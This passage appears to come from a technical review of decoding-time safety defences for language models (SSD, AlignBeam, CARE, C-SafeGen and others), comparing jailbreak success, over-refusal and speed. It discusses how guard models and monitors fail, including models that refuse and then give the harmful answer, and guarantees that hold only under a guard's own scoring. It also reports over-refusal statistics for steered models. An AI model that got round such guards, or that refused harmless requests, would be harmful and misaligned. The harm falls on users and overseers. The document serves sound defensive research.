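Wang, Zhu and Cheng suggest that TinyLlama and Vicuna differ too much in conversational style. The slow start probably also contributes, since SafeDecoding steers hardest at the first two tokens, while SSD uses its mild scheme for the first seven. They state that SSD matches or surpasses the strongest alternatives on the Llama 2 models, but their results don't quite support this. On Llama 2 7B, 6% of GCG attacks succeeded against SSD and none against SafeDecoding, though this difference of three prompts out of 50 means little by itself. None of these attacks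 was adapted to target SSD.

### Over-refusal and usefulness

SSD has its best results on over-refusal. Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave Llama 2 7B the harmless prompts from XSTest, which touch on sensitive topics or sound dangerous, and counted refusals both by matching phrases and by using a language model as a judge.

| Method | Refusals, by judge | Refusals, by phrase |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.0% | 26.8% |
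| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% |
| Fine-tuned target | 29.6% | 49.2% |

SSD added less than one percentage point by the judge's count. The two counts for SafeDecoding are 37 points apart, so many of its answers must contain a typical refusal phrase and still help the user. That would fit a method that pushes the first two tokens towards an apology and then lets the target model continue without steering. Wang, Zhu and Cheng ran this test on only one target model, which already refused a fifth of the harmless prompts.

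They describe the usefulness of the steered models as "largely intact". For conversation this is fair. On a scale from 1 to 5, helpfulness fell by between 0.04 and 0.14 for the three main targets, although it fell by 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Mathematics suffered more, as scores on GSM8K show:

| Target model | No steering | SafeDecoding | SSD | Fine-tuned target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
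| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 | not tested |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | not tested | 75.2 | 10.3 |

With Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, Llama 2 13B lost 5.8 points, or 18% of its score, while SafeDecoding lowered it by less than a point. The likely cause is that TinyLlama keeps a weight of 0.3 throughout the calculation, whereas SafeDecoding stops adjusting the target model's token choices after two tokens. The loss would matter to a developer who chose the larger model for its reasoning.

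SSD looks better than the fine-tuned models, but their scores are suspiciously low. The fall from 81.8 to 10.3 on Llama 3.1 suggests that something went wrong in the tuning, so it may not show the normal effect of retraining. The paper also describes the scores as ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, so they may not equal the percentage of problems solved.

### How much time it saves

Wang, Zhu and Cheng measured the time per token on 50 prompts, a mixture of attacks, ordinary instructions and mathematics. With SSD, Llama 2 13B took 0.71 times its normal time, compared with 1.02 times with SafeDecoding. The speedup was smaller for the smaller targets, with Llama 2 7B taking 0.89 times its normal time and Vicuna 0.92, because TinyLlama's drafts save less time when the target model is already fast.

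As with SecDecoding, "normal" here means a target model that writes one token at a time. Many services no longer work that way. Zhang and colleagues note that Google uses speculative decoding in its AI Overviews, and that the common programs for running language models have it built in. In their tests, ordinary drafting with a 1-billion-parameter model made Llama 3.1 8B 1.76 times as fast on mathematics and 1.33 times as fast on jailbreak prompts. SSD's 0.89 on Llama 2 7B corresponds to 1.12 times normal speed, so drafting saves more time than the steering adds. The models and hardware differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a service that already uses drafting would probably get slower if it switched to SSD.

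Some services relax the check and accept drafts that the target model would have rejected. Zhang and colleagues found that this harms safety much more than ability. Across six such methods, Llama 3.1 8B kept on average 92% of its advantage over the draft model in mathematics but only 68% of its advantage in resisting jailbreaks. Ordinary draft models are easy to jailbreak, and a looser check lets more of their compliance with harmful requests into the answer, mostly through the early tokens. SSD also lets the draft model influence the answer, but it uses a draft model that is safer than the target.

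### Larger targets and shared vocabularies

Wang, Zhu and Cheng didn't have the computing power to test SSD on models larger than 13 billion parameters. In *SafeSpec*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested other defences on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, against seven kinds of jailbreak. SafeDecoding cut the average attack success rate from 65% to 32% on Qwen3-32B and from 51% to 9% on the DeepSeek model. But it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, from 1% to 20% on Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 16% on the DeepSeek model, and both models took over 20% longer on reasoning problems. SecDecoding had no effect on the DeepSeek model. It reduced attack success on Qwen3-32B to 22%, but the model then refused 42% of the harmless prompts.

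In their own system, SafeSpec, a small model drafts a whole step of the answer, and the target model rates its quality in one pass. A small classifier uses the target model's hidden states from that same pass to judge whether the step is safe. If it isn't, the program discards the step, inserts a reminder to check for harm, has the small model write 20 alternatives and keeps the safest. Attack success fell to 7% on both targets, while SafeSpec refused 10% and 12% of harmless prompts. Ordinary reasoning problems ran 2.06 and 1.76 times as fast as without drafting, partly because SafeSpec accepts any step that the target model rates highly, even if the target model would have worded it differently. Drafting can also share computation with output classifiers. *Speculative Probing* (2026) reuses the drafting layers built into some recent models to classify text, and trains fewer than 21,000 parameters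 for each task.

Like similar methods, SSD requires the guard and target to share a vocabulary, though they needn't belong to the same family. TinyLlama and Vicuna both use Llama 2's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has a different one, so Wang, Zhu and Cheng had to replace TinyLlama with Llama 3.2 1B and tune a new guard model.

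## Guard and large model from different families: AlignBeam

If the guard has to share the target model's vocabulary, a developer may have no suitable guard when the target's family lacks a small, safe model. AlignBeam, which Chawla and colleagues published in June 2026, lets a guard from one family steer a target from another.

### Why vocabularies get in the way

Model families usually number their tokens differently, so a program can't average two models' probabilities entry by entry. Matching tokens by spelling solves only part of the problem because two models may also split the same text in different places, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out.

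Suppose the guard model splits "world" into "wor" and "ld", while the target model has a single token for the whole word. If the guard's "wor" is chosen, the target has to continue from a fragment that "ld" never followed in its training data. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports that OLMo 2 gives "world" a probability of 3% after "Hello", but gives "ld" only 0.05% after "Hello wor". Its most likely continuation there produces "Hello worl,".

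The paper's exact solution works in bytes. The program adds up the probabilities of all the valid ways to split the text that lead to the same next byte. But an English token is about 4.5 characters long on average, so the program has to make four or five choices instead of one. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) also describes an exact conversion between two vocabularies, but uses it to train one model on another's predictions, not to steer. AlignBeam uses a rougher translation that keeps the target's own tokens.

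### One token, step by step

At each steered position, both models compute their next-token probabilities, and the program combines them as follows:

1. It turns the guard model's 50 most likely tokens back into text.
2. It splits each piece of text with the target model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, that token stays on the list. Otherwise, the program drops it, which happens to about 12% of the guard's tokens when the families differ.
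3. It gives each remaining token a score of α × guard probability + (1 − α) × target probability, with α = 0.5 by default, and rescales the scores to add up to 1.

In the earlier two-token example, the target gives "Sure" 0.88 and "Sorry" 0.12. Suppose the guard gives "Sorry" 0.90, "Regrettably" 0.05 and "Sure" 0.02. The target's tokenizer splits "Regrettably" into several pieces, so the program drops it. "Sorry" scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.51, and "Sure" scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.45. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.53 and 0.47.

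Only tokens on the guard's list get a score. If "Sure" were not among the guard's top 50, its score would fall from 0.45 to zero, no matter how high a probability the target gave it. The list therefore filters tokens even when α is small.

The program keeps the three highest-scoring tokens as the openings of three answers. It extends each by five tokens, again by mixing, and then the target model finishes all three alone. A judge, another copy of the guard model, rates each answer's harm from 1 to 5, and the user gets the least harmful one. If an opening contains a standard refusal phrase, the program limits the rest of that answer to 26 tokens, because an untuned model has never learned what follows a refusal and soon starts to make things up.

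### From 38% to 92% refusals

The guard was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 3 billion parameters. Chawla and colleagues focused mainly on specialist models, because further training on medical or financial text can weaken a model's refusals. Three of their five targets were specialists, and the other two were general models without chat training. One of the general models, Qwen3-8B-Base, shares the guard's vocabulary and served as a control.

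The table gives refusals, counted by matching phrases, on AdvBench and on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The last column gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, as measured by HarmBench's own judge model.

| Target model | AdvBench refusals | HarmBench refusals | HarmBench attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 50.9% → 8.4% |
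| MedLlama 3 8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 64.7% → 11.4% |
| Finance-Llama3 8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 35.9% → 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 58.1% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, untuned | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 19.2% → 10.2% |
| Average | 38.1% → 91.5% | 25.9% → 76.4% | 45.8% → 10.8% |

Refusals on HarmBench rose by 50 percentage points on average, while harmful answers fell by 35. The figures differ because the unsteered models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. The rise in refusals therefore overstates the gain in safety, based on the paper's own judge's count of harmful answers, although Chawla and colleagues call it a lower bound on the true gain.

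The method also worked on a much larger target. With the same 3-billion-parameter guard, refusals by an untuned Llama 3.1 70B rose from 16.4% to 87.3% on AdvBench and from 9.6% to 71.9% on HarmBench. AlignBeam added little where refusal training was intact. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmless answers to 95.2% of HarmBench requests both with and without it. All of these requests were plain. The method gained almost nothing on WildJailbreak, where longer stories disguise the request.

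DeepSeek-Math's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell only slightly, from 77.0% to 76.6%. For that test, however, Chawla and colleagues gave the guard a more permissive instruction, generated one answer instead of three and left out the judge. Nobody has shown that a single configuration achieves both the refusals and the mathematics score.

### Three tokens do most of the work

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of mixed steps on Llama 3.1 8B to find out how long the guard needs to steer. They set α to 0.85 instead of the usual 0.5. The last column is for OR-Bench-Hard, which contains only harmless prompts.

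| Mixed steps | AdvBench refusals | HarmBench refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AlignBeam | 17.5% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| 0 (three openings and a judge only) | 30.4% | 17.4% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 22.8% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 32.4% |

The first three steps brought most of the gain. Going from 6 to 20 steps added few refusals of harmful requests but many refusals of harmless ones. This fits SafeDecoding's results with two tokens and Qi and colleagues' findings on shallow alignment.

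AlignBeam refused more often without its judge. When Chawla and colleagues removed the judge and returned the answer with the highest mixing score, refusals rose from 94.4% to 97.9% on AdvBench and from 79.6% to 81.4% on HarmBench. A developer could therefore generate only one answer, which would more than halve the running time.

### Against Llama Guard and against a fixed sentence

Unlike most papers on steering, this one tests an output classifier on the same target model. Chawla and colleagues ran Llama Guard with Llama 3.1 8B, once to screen requests and once to screen answers. They also tried a much simpler defence that starts every answer with "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the target model continue.

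| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench refusals | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 50.9% | 11.0% |
| AlignBeam | 79.6% | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| Fixed opening | 82.0% | 8.4% | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard on requests | 98.2% | 1.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama Guard on answers | 98.2% | 0.6% | 34.6% |

Llama Guard stopped more harmful answers but refused more harmless prompts. Chawla and colleagues conclude that AlignBeam strikes the better balance, but this is true only for a developer who would accept seven or eight more harmful answers per hundred requests in exchange for twelve fewer needless refusals. The refusal rates on harmless prompts are also far from what ordinary users would experience, because *OR-Bench* built its hard set from prompts that several of the largest or newest models had already refused.

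Counting refusals by phrase matching probably favours AlignBeam on those harmless prompts, because it finds all of a filter's stock refusals but misses some that a steered model puts in its own words. This effect can be large. In another of the paper's experiments, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the guard instead, phrase matching found refusals in only 7.1% of the AdvBench answers, although the judge rated 99.6% of them harmless. The phrase list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", which may explain much of the gap. AlignBeam's true rate of over-refusal could therefore be well above 22.3%, but the paper has no usable count by a judge to check this.

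The fixed opening weakens the case for steering more, because it needs no guard model and did as well as AlignBeam on harmful requests by either count. Qi and colleagues had already found the same effect with GPT-4 as the judge. An untuned Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text rarely contains a refusal followed by compliance, so even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing once its answer begins with a refusal.

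The fixed opening's 23.7% refusal rate on harmless prompts is hard to believe, however, because the opening contains "I cannot" and a count over whole answers would have come to 100%. Chawla and colleagues apparently searched only the text that followed. The shop owner who asks about theft would still get an answer that begins by refusing, whatever came next. A fixed opening is useful only if something else first decides which requests should get it.

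### What the guard model contributes

A guard model is therefore worth running if it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful. With AlignBeam, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 22.3% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, so the guard clearly helps to distinguish them to some extent.

Chawla and colleagues tried to measure the guard's share by replacing it with the untuned version of the same model. Refusals fell on every set of harmful requests:

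| Guard model | AdvBench | HarmBench | Sorry-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Untuned Qwen2.5 3B | 69.4% | 52.1% | 35.2% | 25.4% |
| Safety-tuned Qwen2.5 3B | 94.4% | 79.6% | 61.4% | 22.3% |

Safety tuning added about 25 percentage points on each set of harmful requests, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. This is good evidence that the tuning matters, since the two guards are the same size and need the same compute to run.

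The paper attributes the rest of the gain, up to 52 points, to choosing among several answers. The experiment with zero mixed steps contradicts this, because choosing among three answers there raised AdvBench refusals only to 30.4%. More likely, the untuned guard already favored refusals. Untuned Qwen models can be cautious even without steering, and Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests that way. In the main experiments, the guard also received a two-line safety instruction, and removing it lowered HarmBench refusals from 80.2% to 66.5%. A guard from a less cautious family might have contributed much less before tuning.

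### Inherited caution

The target model also picks up the guard's mistakes. With AlignBeam, Llama 3.1 8B refused twice as many of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard as it did without it, and refusals on another harmless set, JBB-Benign, rose from 10% to 26%. Reducing the guard's influence didn't help much. Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard were 17.8%, 20.2% and 19.2% at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.75, while refusals of harmful requests more than doubled between α = 0.1 and 0.5. A developer who wants fewer needless refusals would do better to look for a better guard than to lower α.

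A very small guard made things worse. Chawla and colleagues steered an untuned Qwen2.5 7B with chat models from the same family:

| Size of guard model | HarmBench refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 62.8% |

With the small guard, the target refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. The results suggest that a guard with 0.5 billion parameters may be too small to tell a dangerous request from one that only looks dangerous. The paper concludes that a guard's calibration matters more than its size, but these two guards differ mainly in size.

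Chawla and colleagues' most alarming figure for over-refusal includes refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. Refusals by Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe counterparts that a model should refuse. A perfect model would refuse 44.4% of the 450 prompts, so 40.0% could reflect good judgement, excessive caution or anything in between. A second run with the same settings gave only 24.4%.

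The paper makes the opposite mistake with OR-Bench-Toxic, where refusals rose from 12.3% to 56.8%. It describes these prompts as harmless and counts the increase as a drawback. *OR-Bench* includes them as toxic prompts that a model should refuse, to catch models that answer everything. The increase is therefore an improvement, though over 40% of the prompts still get no recognisable refusal.

### A refusal followed by the answer

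Steering for only a short period can fail, as it did with DeepSeek-Math. With the usual six mixed steps, the model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Its developers had trained it to solve whatever problem a user sets, and apparently nothing in that training taught it to stop after "I cannot help with that".

Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to 20 steps for this model, which made the problem much rarer, but 15% of HarmBench requests still got a harmful answer. Phrase matching alone would have missed these failures. The safety tests also limited every answer to 150 tokens, which may have cut some answers off before they turned harmful.

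Starting an answer with a refusal is thus a reliable defence only if the target model continues the refusal. The untuned Llama and Gemma models that Qi and colleagues tested usually continued it, but the mathematics specialist often didn't. A developer who adds a guard to a specialist model should have a judge check complete answers, not just the first few words.

### Letting the guard write the opening

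If the opening of an answer matters most, the guard model can also write it as ordinary text. The target model then splits that text into its own tokens, so the two models' vocabularies don't have to match. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) call their version *weak-to-strong decoding* in *Well Begun is Half Done*. Their guard, Pilot-3B, is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on preferred and rejected answers to about 31,000 prompts. Pilot-3B starts the answer, and an untuned target with 27 or 70 billion parameters finishes it.

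The target takes over once the guard's text is predictable enough. The program computes the probability the target would have given each of the guard's last six tokens, and switches when the geometric mean of these probabilities reaches 0.8. If the target gives five tokens a probability of 0.9 and the sixth 0.7, the mean is 0.86 and the target takes over. If the sixth gets only 0.1, the mean is 0.62 and the guard keeps writing, up to a default limit of 512 tokens.

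Song and colleagues compared the answers to HH-RLHF prompts with reference answers. The table shows how often a reward model rated the tested answer as more harmless.

| Target model | Alone | With ARGS | With CARDS | With the guard's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 47% | 25% | 46% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 30% | 51% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 34% | 66% | 98% |

The guard's opening worked equally well for Gemma, which comes from a different family. On the math benchmark GSM8K, the two Llama models scored about 82% with and without the guard, and Gemma's score rose from 82.6% to 85.5%.

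These results compare answers by their reward-model scores and don't measure how many were harmful, and the test included no jailbreaks. Song and colleagues also don't report how Pilot-3B would have scored on harmlessness by itself, though it may have written much of the text. In a sample of 100 answers to general requests, the switch came in the middle of a detailed answer in 57 cases. DeepSeek-Math illustrates a further weakness of the switching rule, which is that a target can predict the last six tokens of a refusal perfectly and still follow them with the recipe.

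*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), which Gan and colleagues tested with different pairs of models, lets the guard step in at any point in the answer where the target is uncertain. The guard inserts whole words because fragments caused problems even when both models came from the same family. When a small Llama 2 chat model supplied "Sure" without the comma, the large model tended to add "ly" and continue from "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

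The trigger relies on a finding by Fei and colleagues that an untuned model is usually uncertain where a tuned model would choose differently. The untuned model gave no token a probability above 0.5 at more than 80% of the positions where the tuned model's first choice was not among the untuned model's top three, compared with 11% of all positions. In most tests, the guard supplied about a tenth of the tokens, mainly openings, list numbers and linking words.

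With Llama 2 7B Chat as its guard, the untuned Gemma 2 27B rose from 6.7% to 65.3% on GSM8K, while Llama 2 70B Chat scored 48.5%. Most of this gain can't be new reasoning ability, because Song and colleagues measured 82.6% for the same untuned Gemma after showing it four worked examples. The guard mainly got the model to answer the question in the expected form.

The evidence on safety is more limited. GPT-4o rated answers to safety-critical prompts as much safer with nudging than without it, but Fei and colleagues tested no attacks. They also warn that a small model trained to be harmful could nudge a large one in the same way. As with BlendIn, the trigger may fail on a specialist model whose training has made it confident about complying.

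## A guard that makes the model back up and retry: CARE and C-SafeGen

Most of the methods so far keep every token once it is chosen, so a guard model that detects danger late can only steer the text that follows. A program can instead delete the last stretch of text and have the target model write it again, as CARDS does with segments that score badly.

Researchers first had models back up and retry without a separate guard model. *RAIN* (2023) describes a model that evaluates its own text as it writes and can rewind. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains the target model to produce a reset marker after unsafe text and start the answer again. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that discarding pages of text over one bad sentence is wasteful, and trains the model to return to any earlier point. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model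 specifies how many tokens to delete. All of these methods rely on the target model to detect its own mistakes. *CARE*, which Hu, Huang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses a guard model to detect them instead.

### A buffer that the reader can't see

In its main experiment, CARE holds back the newest 40 tokens of the answer in a buffer and works as follows:

1. The target model writes as usual. Each new token enters the buffer, and the oldest one moves to the reader's screen.
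2. After every 20 tokens, the guard model takes in the request and the whole answer so far, including the buffer, and labels the text safe or unsafe. Each token therefore goes through two checks before the reader sees it.
3. If the label is "unsafe", the program deletes the 40 hidden tokens. It also restores the target model's stored computations for the earlier text, so the model can continue from there without processing it again.
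4. The target model writes 40 new tokens under an *intervention*, which can be any steering method or a change to the prompt, and the guard model checks again.
5. If the text is still unsafe, the program repeats the last two steps, up to five attempts in all. If every attempt fails, it gives up and lets the answer continue.

Suppose the answer to the would-be thief starts with general remarks about shops, and the guard model flags it at token 60. The program deletes tokens 21 to 60. The first 20 are already on the screen, so the new text has to continue from them. If they include "Sure, here is how", the target model is likely to start giving tips on stealing again.

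### The pilot study: steering every token

Hu and colleagues designed CARE after a pilot study of *contrastive decoding* applied to every token of every answer. The target was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model. The second model was an uncensored version of the same model, with instructions to obey every command and ignore moral and legal constraints. It was therefore as large as the target, so the pilot didn't test a small guard model. The rule was

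new logit = target logit − α × uncensored model's logit

As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. But among the answers that had been safe without steering, quality fell from 64.5 to almost zero. Quality is the win rate against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o itself.

Hu and colleagues conclude that steering should not apply to all answers alike, but the formula suggests a narrower explanation. Suppose both models give "pets" a logit of 10 and "pencils" a logit of 0 after "Cats are popular". At α = 0.5, the gap between the two words shrinks from 10 to 5. At α = 1, it disappears, and "pencils" becomes as likely as "pets". DExperts and proxy-tuning avoid this by using the difference between two small models' logits. Preferences that the small models share cancel out, so the gap stays at 10.

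The collapse is therefore good evidence against this form of contrastive decoding at full strength, but weak evidence about proxy-tuning or SecDecoding. Hu and colleagues also tested always-on ARGS, which did not ruin the text. At its strongest setting, it scored 53.12 for quality over all answers, but it barely improved safety, and 11.59% of answers were still harmful.

### Steering only after a flag

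CARE intervenes only when the guard model flags an answer. With contrastive decoding as the intervention, again at α = 1, the share of harmful answers fell to 4.57%. Quality over all answers was 49.63, compared with 0.01 when contrastive decoding was always on. The pilot's quality score of 64.5 isn't directly comparable because it covered only originally safe answers.

Hu and colleagues also propose their own intervention, *introspection*. After the guard raises a flag, the program shows the target model the request and its answer so far, and asks it for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The program puts the self-criticism into the empty buffer, and the target model continues from there. The table compares the interventions on BeaverTails prompts, with a 40-token buffer.

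| How the target model rewrites the flagged text | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usual, with a new random draw | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| With ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| With contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Starting from the fixed apology only | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Starting from a self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Backing up does little by itself. With up to five fresh attempts and no other change, the share of harmful answers fell only from 12.28% to 10.06%. The target model usually writes similar text again because the request and the first part of the answer are unchanged.

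The instruction to reflect and the fixed opening words both contribute to the improvement from self-criticism. The apology alone reduced the harmful share to 6.09%, the instruction without a fixed opening reduced it to 5.79%, and the two together reduced it to 4.53%. Starting with "...wait..." instead of the apology worked about as well, at 4.44%. The effect of the apology alone is consistent with the AlignBeam results for a fixed refusal opening, although CARE inserts the phrase in the middle of an answer and only after the guard flags the text.

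Contrastive decoding was about as safe as self-criticism but lowered quality more. The rewritten passages were probably as broken as the text in the pilot. That would explain why quality fell by almost 9 points compared with ordinary rewriting, even though most answers needed no rewriting. It would also mean that some of the safety came from text too garbled to be harmful.

The published examples show how a self-criticism changes an answer. One user asks how people fake being hit by a car to extort money from drivers. The unsteered model lists the tricks. With CARE, the model breaks off partway through the second trick, apologises, and turns to how drivers can protect themselves. That would suit a worried driver, and a similar change might suit the shop owner. Another user asks how to find out where a girl he likes lives. The model apologises three times in that answer, and between apologies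 it keeps returning to mutual friends and social media. Hu and colleagues describe the process as invisible to the user, but the user still sees the apologies, even though the deleted text is hidden.

### What "average wait tokens" measures

The last column of the table measures the delay for the reader. For one answer, the calculation is

wait tokens = buffer length × (1 + number of rewrites)

The reader waits for 40 tokens before the first word appears, and for another 40 each time the target model has to refill the buffer. If the model produces 50 tokens per second, the wait is 0.8 seconds for an answer with no flags and 2.4 seconds (120 tokens) for one with two rewrites. The average wait of 57.06 tokens for self-criticism corresponds to 0.43 rewrites per answer.

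Counting tokens makes the figure independent of the hardware, but leaves out the guard model's computing time. This omission matters most for ARGS, which has the guard model score ten candidates for every rewritten token. Rewriting a 40-token buffer therefore takes 400 scores, but it counts the same as 40 tokens of ordinary text.

A simpler variant rolls back once, applies the intervention to the rest of the answer and stops checking. Its average wait is 40 tokens, because after the rollback the new text can go straight to the reader. With contrastive decoding at α = 1, it produced fewer harmful answers than the full loop (3.54% of its answers were harmful), but its quality score was also lower, at 45.41. At α = 0.75, 9.57% of its answers were harmful, compared with 7.32% for the full loop.

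A longer buffer helped more than extra retries. With a 20-token buffer, the share of harmful answers levelled off at about 4.5%, however many retries the program was allowed. With a longer buffer and a single retry, it fell to about 1%, with an average wait of about 120 tokens. A longer buffer lets the program delete more of the lead-up to the harmful text. But the longest buffer tested was 60 tokens, so that wait implies about one rewrite per answer, even though only 12% of the unsteered answers were harmful. Many of those rewrites may have been unnecessary. Hu and colleagues don't report how often CARE intervened needlessly, so it is unclear how selective it is at that setting.

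### Whose verdict counts

The guard model in these experiments was a classifier with 13 billion parameters, almost twice as many as the target model. The same classifier decided which finished answers counted as harmful, so an answer that passed every check was unlikely to count as harmful at the end. The results also omit any harm that the classifier can't recognise.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, though several of them also worked on CARE. They replaced the guard model with a 4-billion-parameter one that labels each token as it arrives, and used Qwen3-4B as the target. They used WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier, and a much larger Qwen model to judge the safety of the answers.

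| Qwen3-4B | Safe answers, larger Qwen | Safe answers, WildGuard | Quality | Average wait tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 47.5% → 85.7% | 64.7% → 95.7% | 50.0 → 66.4 | 70.1 |
| With written reasoning | 43.8% → 72.0% | 59.0% → 88.9% | 58.1 → 67.8 | 101.0 |

The gains are large under both judges, so they don't depend on using the guard model to score answers it helped steer. A guard model as small as the 4-billion-parameter target was enough. The rise in quality is probably specific to these prompts. About half of the unsteered answers were unsafe, so many of the requests must have been harmful, and a judge may well prefer a careful reply to a harmful one. A set of ordinary questions would be a better test for any loss of quality from CARE.

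A developer could avoid running a guard model by having the target model check itself. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) stops the target model every 32 tokens and compares the probabilities the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as descriptions of its text. If "harmful" is more likely, generation returns to the last checkpoint that passed. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this cut the attack success rate from 77.5% to 5.9%.

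In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested the method on models that write out their reasoning before answering, and it did much worse. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate stayed at 86.9%. On Olmo 3 7B, it fell from 70.6% to 38.0%, but over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 43.5%. On Phi-4, over-refusal rose from 38.5% to 70.6%. Ri and colleagues also found that once the first fifth of the reasoning is fixed, new continuations nearly always lead to the same decision to comply or refuse. Rolling back a few dozen tokens from a later point would therefore rarely change the outcome without a stronger intervention.

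### C-SafeGen: checking at the end of each claim

A fixed interval can end in the middle of a sentence, where the text is hard to judge. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks at the end of each claim instead. It treats a claim as ending when the claim has reached a minimum length and the target model gives a full stop or a line break a high enough probability. The guard model then estimates the probability that the text so far is safe, and the probability that it belongs to each of several unsafe categories, such as violence.

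The program deletes the latest claim if

probability of "safe" − highest probability of any unsafe category ≤ threshold

Suppose the guard model gives a claim a score of 0.7 for "safe", and its highest score for any unsafe category is 0.2. The difference is 0.5, so the program deletes the claim if the threshold is 0.6 and keeps it if the threshold is 0.4. After a deletion, the target model writes a new claim, starting from the end of the claim before the deleted one. If the target model has been stuck at the same point for too long, the program adds random noise to its stored computations, or masks parts of them, to get different text.

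The formula yields only 0 or 1, so the decision to delete a claim isn't random, even though Kang and colleagues call the rule a backtracking probability and their algorithm draws a random number to apply it. The formula also doesn't match their description of the threshold, which is that 1 strictly enforces the guard model's verdict and 0 amounts to ordinary decoding. By the formula, a threshold of 1 would delete every claim, and a threshold of 0 would still delete any claim for which an unsafe category is at least as likely as "safe".

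### What the certificate covers

C-SafeGen's main addition to this kind of loop is a certified limit on risk. The *risk* of an answer is the guard model's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe. To certify a setting, Kang and colleagues run the whole system on a set of calibration prompts, average the risk of the answers, and compute an upper bound that allows for chance. If 200 prompts give an average risk of 5%, the bound at 95% confidence is about 9%. With 2,000 prompts and the same average, it is about 6%.

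The program can also search for settings that keep the risk below a chosen level, such as 10%. Testing many settings makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the program has to divide the permitted error among them. For example, it could test each of ten settings at an error of 0.5% to keep the total within 5%.

The proof limits only the average risk across answers, although the theorem as written appears to limit the risk of each one. A system certified at 10% could therefore produce one answer in ten that the guard model rates as certainly unsafe and nine that it rates as perfectly safe. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, state the same kind of bound more clearly for models that look up documents.

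Like the value filter's calibration, the bound holds only for prompts from the same mix as the calibration prompts. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack can therefore break it. The conference abstract of *C-SafeGen* mentions an extension to prompts that arrive one after another (online certification), but the later version leaves this to future work.

Most importantly, the certificate covers only risk as scored by the guard model. If the guard model assigns a 1% risk to a working bomb recipe, the recipe counts as a 1% risk in the certificate. InferenceGuard's guarantee has the same limit.

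### Does backtracking distort the answers?

A further theorem is that, without the added noise, backtracking produces exactly the answers that the target model would give if every complete answer the guard model rejects were discarded. The theorem assumes that once a claim is unsafe, no later text can make the answer safe again. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, "Thieves hide small items in a pushchair" might look unsafe by itself, but the next sentence may tell shop staff how to respond.

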